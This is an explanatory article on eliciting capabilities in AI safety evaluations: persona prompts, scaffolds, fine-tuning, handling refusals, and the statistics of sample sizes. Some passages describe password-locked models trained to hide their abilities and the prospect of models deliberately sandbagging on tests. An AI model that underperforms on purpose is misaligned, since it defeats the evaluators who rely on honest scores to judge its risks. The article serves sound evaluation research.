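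The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that minimize this problem. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed about their methods. Anthropic reported revising its prompts for tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after analyzing failures. Google DeepMind reported prompt engineering for tests on those weapons and on cybersecurity. In its document on GPT-5, OpenAI reported using custom prompts where relevant, but didn't specify in which tests. The comparison lists no elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The entries concern models from 2025 and name types of technique rather than actual prompts, so readers can't tell from them whether a reported score came from a plain prompt or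 an expert persona.

### Prompts, examples and further training

A persona is the cheapest way to try to elicit an ability, and the alternatives require more work or more access to the model.

| Method | What the tester needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expert persona | One sentence | Usually changes accuracy very little |
| Solved examples in the prompt ("few-shot" prompting) | A few correct answers | Formatting can affect the score |
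| Tools and a scaffold | Software suited to the task | The score also depends on the software |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Permission to train the model, and good demonstrations | May teach the model new skills |
| Reinforcement learning | Permission to train the model, and a way to check answers | Fails if the model almost never succeeds |

A scaffold is software that controls which prompts a model receives and which tools it can use at each step. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), five models attempted general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts online and reading files, with three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on the harder tasks. Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but on those tasks Opus was the most sensitive of the three Claude models in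 the same analysis. One scaffold used a different web tool from the other two, so the scaffold's structure may not account for the whole gap.

One of the three scaffolds has the same model act as a planner, an actor and a rater. These roles divide the work into stages and let the model review its progress, so an improvement with this scaffold wouldn't show that a role name makes the model more capable.

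Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether it recovers abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Only a few natural cases of hidden ability are known, so they created their own. They trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

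On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. On MMLU, where the answer is only a letter, the researchers needed a few hundred examples. Training on examples from one subject often improved performance in others.

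Demonstrations worked less well when they came from an older, weaker model. The locked model did better than that model but often stayed far below its own hidden level of ability. This matters when testing for dangerous abilities, because a model may eventually be better at a task than the people who write the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to check answers. It recovered most of the performance on code but did worse on math, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

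These experiments don't show that fine-tuning is better than a well-chosen prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues didn't try to make their models resist clever prompts, and they consider the models a poor fit for judging methods based on prompting. The experiments do provide a little information about solved examples, because every MMLU prompt included one. The locked model still answered badly without the password, but only because the researchers had trained it to do so. Formatting is another problem with few-shot prompts. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, cites a 2023 finding that small formatting changes moved some open models' accuracy by up to 76 points.

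METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) raises the possibility that capable models will hold back on some tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that underperform deliberately without being trained to. A persona prompt offers little protection against deliberate underperformance, since it relies on the model's cooperation.

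Fine-tuning could still help show what a persona does. On the last-letter task, for instance, a job title greatly improved GPT-4's score. If fine-tuning on a couple of worked examples produced the same gain without a persona, that would confirm that the ability was easy to reach in other ways. Testers who can't train a model could put the examples in the prompt instead. In a test of dangerous abilities, an expert persona is worth trying because it takes almost no work, but most of the effort should go into tools, reasoning time and, where possible, fine-tuning.

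### Refusals in a capability score

Testers can learn about a model's willingness to help from a refusal, but almost nothing about its ability. Suppose a model receives 200 questions about dangerous chemistry. It refuses 80 and answers 120, of which 90 are right. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 45 percent, although it got 75 percent of the questions it attempted right. Had it answered the other 80, its score could have been anywhere from 45 to 85 percent. A developer who considers a model safe if it scores below 60 percent could therefore approve this one when its ability is well above that threshold.

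The 75 percent figure isn't a reliable substitute because the model may have refused the hardest questions or the easiest, so testers need to obtain the missing answers. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines class refusals as "spurious" failures, which are weak evidence about ability and which a small amount of further training can usually remove. The same category includes mistakenly claiming to be unable to use the internet and leaving part of a task for someone else to finish. Testers should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. METR described these guidelines as informed guesses that it hadn't yet fully tested.

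Counting every refusal as a success would make no sense when comparing personas, because the persona that refused most could get the highest score, though it is a cautious choice in a safety test. A better solution is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained without the usual refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported using such versions in dangerous-capability tests. Testers can also use them to tell whether a persona changes a model's ability or its willingness to answer. If "you are a chemistry professor" raises the ordinary model's score but not the helpful-only version's, the persona probably made the model more willing to answer and didn't improve its chemistry.

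Abstentions need different treatment, since a model that replies "I don't know" may really be unable to answer. Ling and colleagues' models, for example, could apparently solve only some of the logic problems they had declined. Testers can ask for a best guess on every question and report the result next to the original score, to show how much abstaining lowered it.

Technical failures can distort a comparison in the same way. In Starace's experiment, a software fault prevented Opus from finishing about a fifth of its attempts at the harder tasks with two of the scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 14 points when those attempts were counted as wrong and 28 points when they were excluded. Starace reports accuracy for all attempts and for completed attempts, so readers can see how much the fault mattered.

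In a propensity test, by contrast, refusals are often the behavior testers want to measure. Patching them or running the question again would remove that result.

### A protocol for testing a persona

Suppose someone wants to know whether an expert persona improves a model's answers to chemistry questions. A useful experiment would ask the same questions under at least five conditions.

| Condition | Example |
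|---|---|
| No persona | The question alone |
| Neutral text of equal length | "The question below is in English." |
| Mismatched persona | "You are an expert in medieval history." |
| Matching persona | "You are an expert in organic chemistry." |
| Plain instruction | "Work through the problem before you answer." |

The neutral text should have as many tokens as the persona and contain no hint about the subject. The plain instruction is included because a persona might help only by making the model reason in writing. Any system prompt the product already has should stay the same in every condition, and the added text should always go in the same place.

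Each condition also needs several wordings, such as "You are a chemist" and "Answer as an experienced chemist would". Apollo Research cites an Anthropic post in which replacing (A) with [A] changed accuracy by about five points, more than most personas do. The average over the wordings estimates the result a typical user would get, and the range shows how much the result depends on phrasing.

Testers who want the model's best performance will instead choose the wording that works best, and they need to choose it on different questions from those used for the final score. If four wordings all have a true accuracy of 70 percent and are tested on 254 questions, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.9 points. If the four scores were independent, the highest would on average be about 3 points above the true accuracy. Because the wordings are tested on the same questions, the excess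 would be smaller, but it would still look like a benefit of the winning persona.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting the questions into three sets to avoid this problem. A handful are for exploration, 70 to 80 percent are for comparing prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent are for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, and the share used for comparing prompts can be much smaller when there are many questions. Testers shouldn't look at the final set while they are still revising prompts. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union, and its guidance is mostly about capability tests. METR's guidelines add that if a model scores much higher on the questions used for development than on the final ones, the testers may have tailored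 the prompt too closely to the development questions.

Testers have to choose a persona again for each model. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) found that a good prompt for GPT-4o is not necessarily good for GPT-5, because detailed instructions can interfere with the way a stronger model already reasons. A persona chosen using a cheap model may therefore have no effect on the expensive model the tester cares about, or may harm its performance.

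Before collecting data, testers should write down their main measure, the smallest difference they care about and the number of questions. They should then run a small pilot and read some of the transcripts to catch answers that the grading program misreads or the token limit cuts off. Time limits, reasoning settings, model version and provider should be the same in every condition. If another model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades from every condition, in case it favors a persona's style.

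The final report should give the attempt rate, the accuracy on attempted questions, and the numbers of refusals, abstentions and technical failures for each condition. These figures show whether a higher score came from better answers or from more of them. The report should also include the exact prompts, including those that didn't work. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, asks its researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones. This matters especially for personas, because if someone tries 30 of them and publishes only the best, readers can't judge how much of the gain was luck.

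### How many questions are enough?

Persona effects on accuracy are usually small, so experiments need a lot of questions to detect them. Suppose a model gets about 70 percent of questions right, and a tester wants to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. The usual standards are a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If the two conditions use different questions, each needs approximately:

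n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the accuracy, d is the difference, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 comes from the power. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.02, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.42 ÷ 0.0004, or about 8,200 questions per condition. Detecting a 1-point difference would take four times as many questions.

Testers can do much better by asking the same questions in both conditions. With different questions, one condition may get an easier set by chance, and the experiment has to be large enough for such differences to even out. With the same questions, difficulty affects both conditions equally. A question that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, adds nothing to the difference between the scores. Only the questions whose result changes matter. If f is their share of the total, the number needed is approximately:

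n = 7.84 × f ÷ d²

| Questions whose result changes | Questions needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|
| 5% | 980 |
| 10% | 1,960 |
| 20% | 3,920 |
| 42% | 8,232 |

In the second row, a 2-point gain means that the persona changes 6 percent of the answers from wrong to right and 4 percent from right to wrong. The experiment then needs about 2,000 questions and 4,000 answers, while the unpaired version needs about 16,400 questions and 16,400 answers. The last row shows the case where pairing saves nothing because the two sets of answers are unrelated, which at 70 percent accuracy means that they differ 42 percent of the time.

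Real experiments can use far fewer questions than these numbers. In Kim and colleagues' test on the 254 questions of AQuA, a persona changed almost 30 percent of the results and raised accuracy by 2 points. Reliably detecting a gain that size would have taken about 5,800 questions. GPQA-Diamond, a popular subset of GPQA, is even smaller than AQuA, with 198 questions. At 70 percent accuracy, a test on it could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points without pairing, or about 6 points with pairing if 10 percent of the results changed.

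A model's answers vary, so some results would change even if the tester ran the same prompt twice. Running the no-persona condition twice shows how often this happens. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this variation, but three answers to one question give less information than one answer to each of three questions. Starace's analysis accounts for this by repeatedly drawing random sets of questions and keeping all attempts at each question together. It also uses the same drawn questions for all three scaffolds, which preserves the advantage of pairing. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends a more elaborate statistical model that, in many cases, measures the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques.

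Testers also need more questions when they make several comparisons. A tester who would announce a success if the persona beat any one of three controls has three chances of a false positive. A standard correction for this increases the number of questions needed by about a third, from 1,960 to roughly 2,600 in the example where 10 percent of results change. To claim that expertise itself matters, the tester should require the matching persona to beat all three controls (the plain question, the neutral text and the mismatched persona).

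Propensity tests need many conversations when the behavior is rare. If a model with a certain persona gives a dangerous reply in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37 percent chance of finding none. A tester would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and many more to tell whether the persona made such replies more common.
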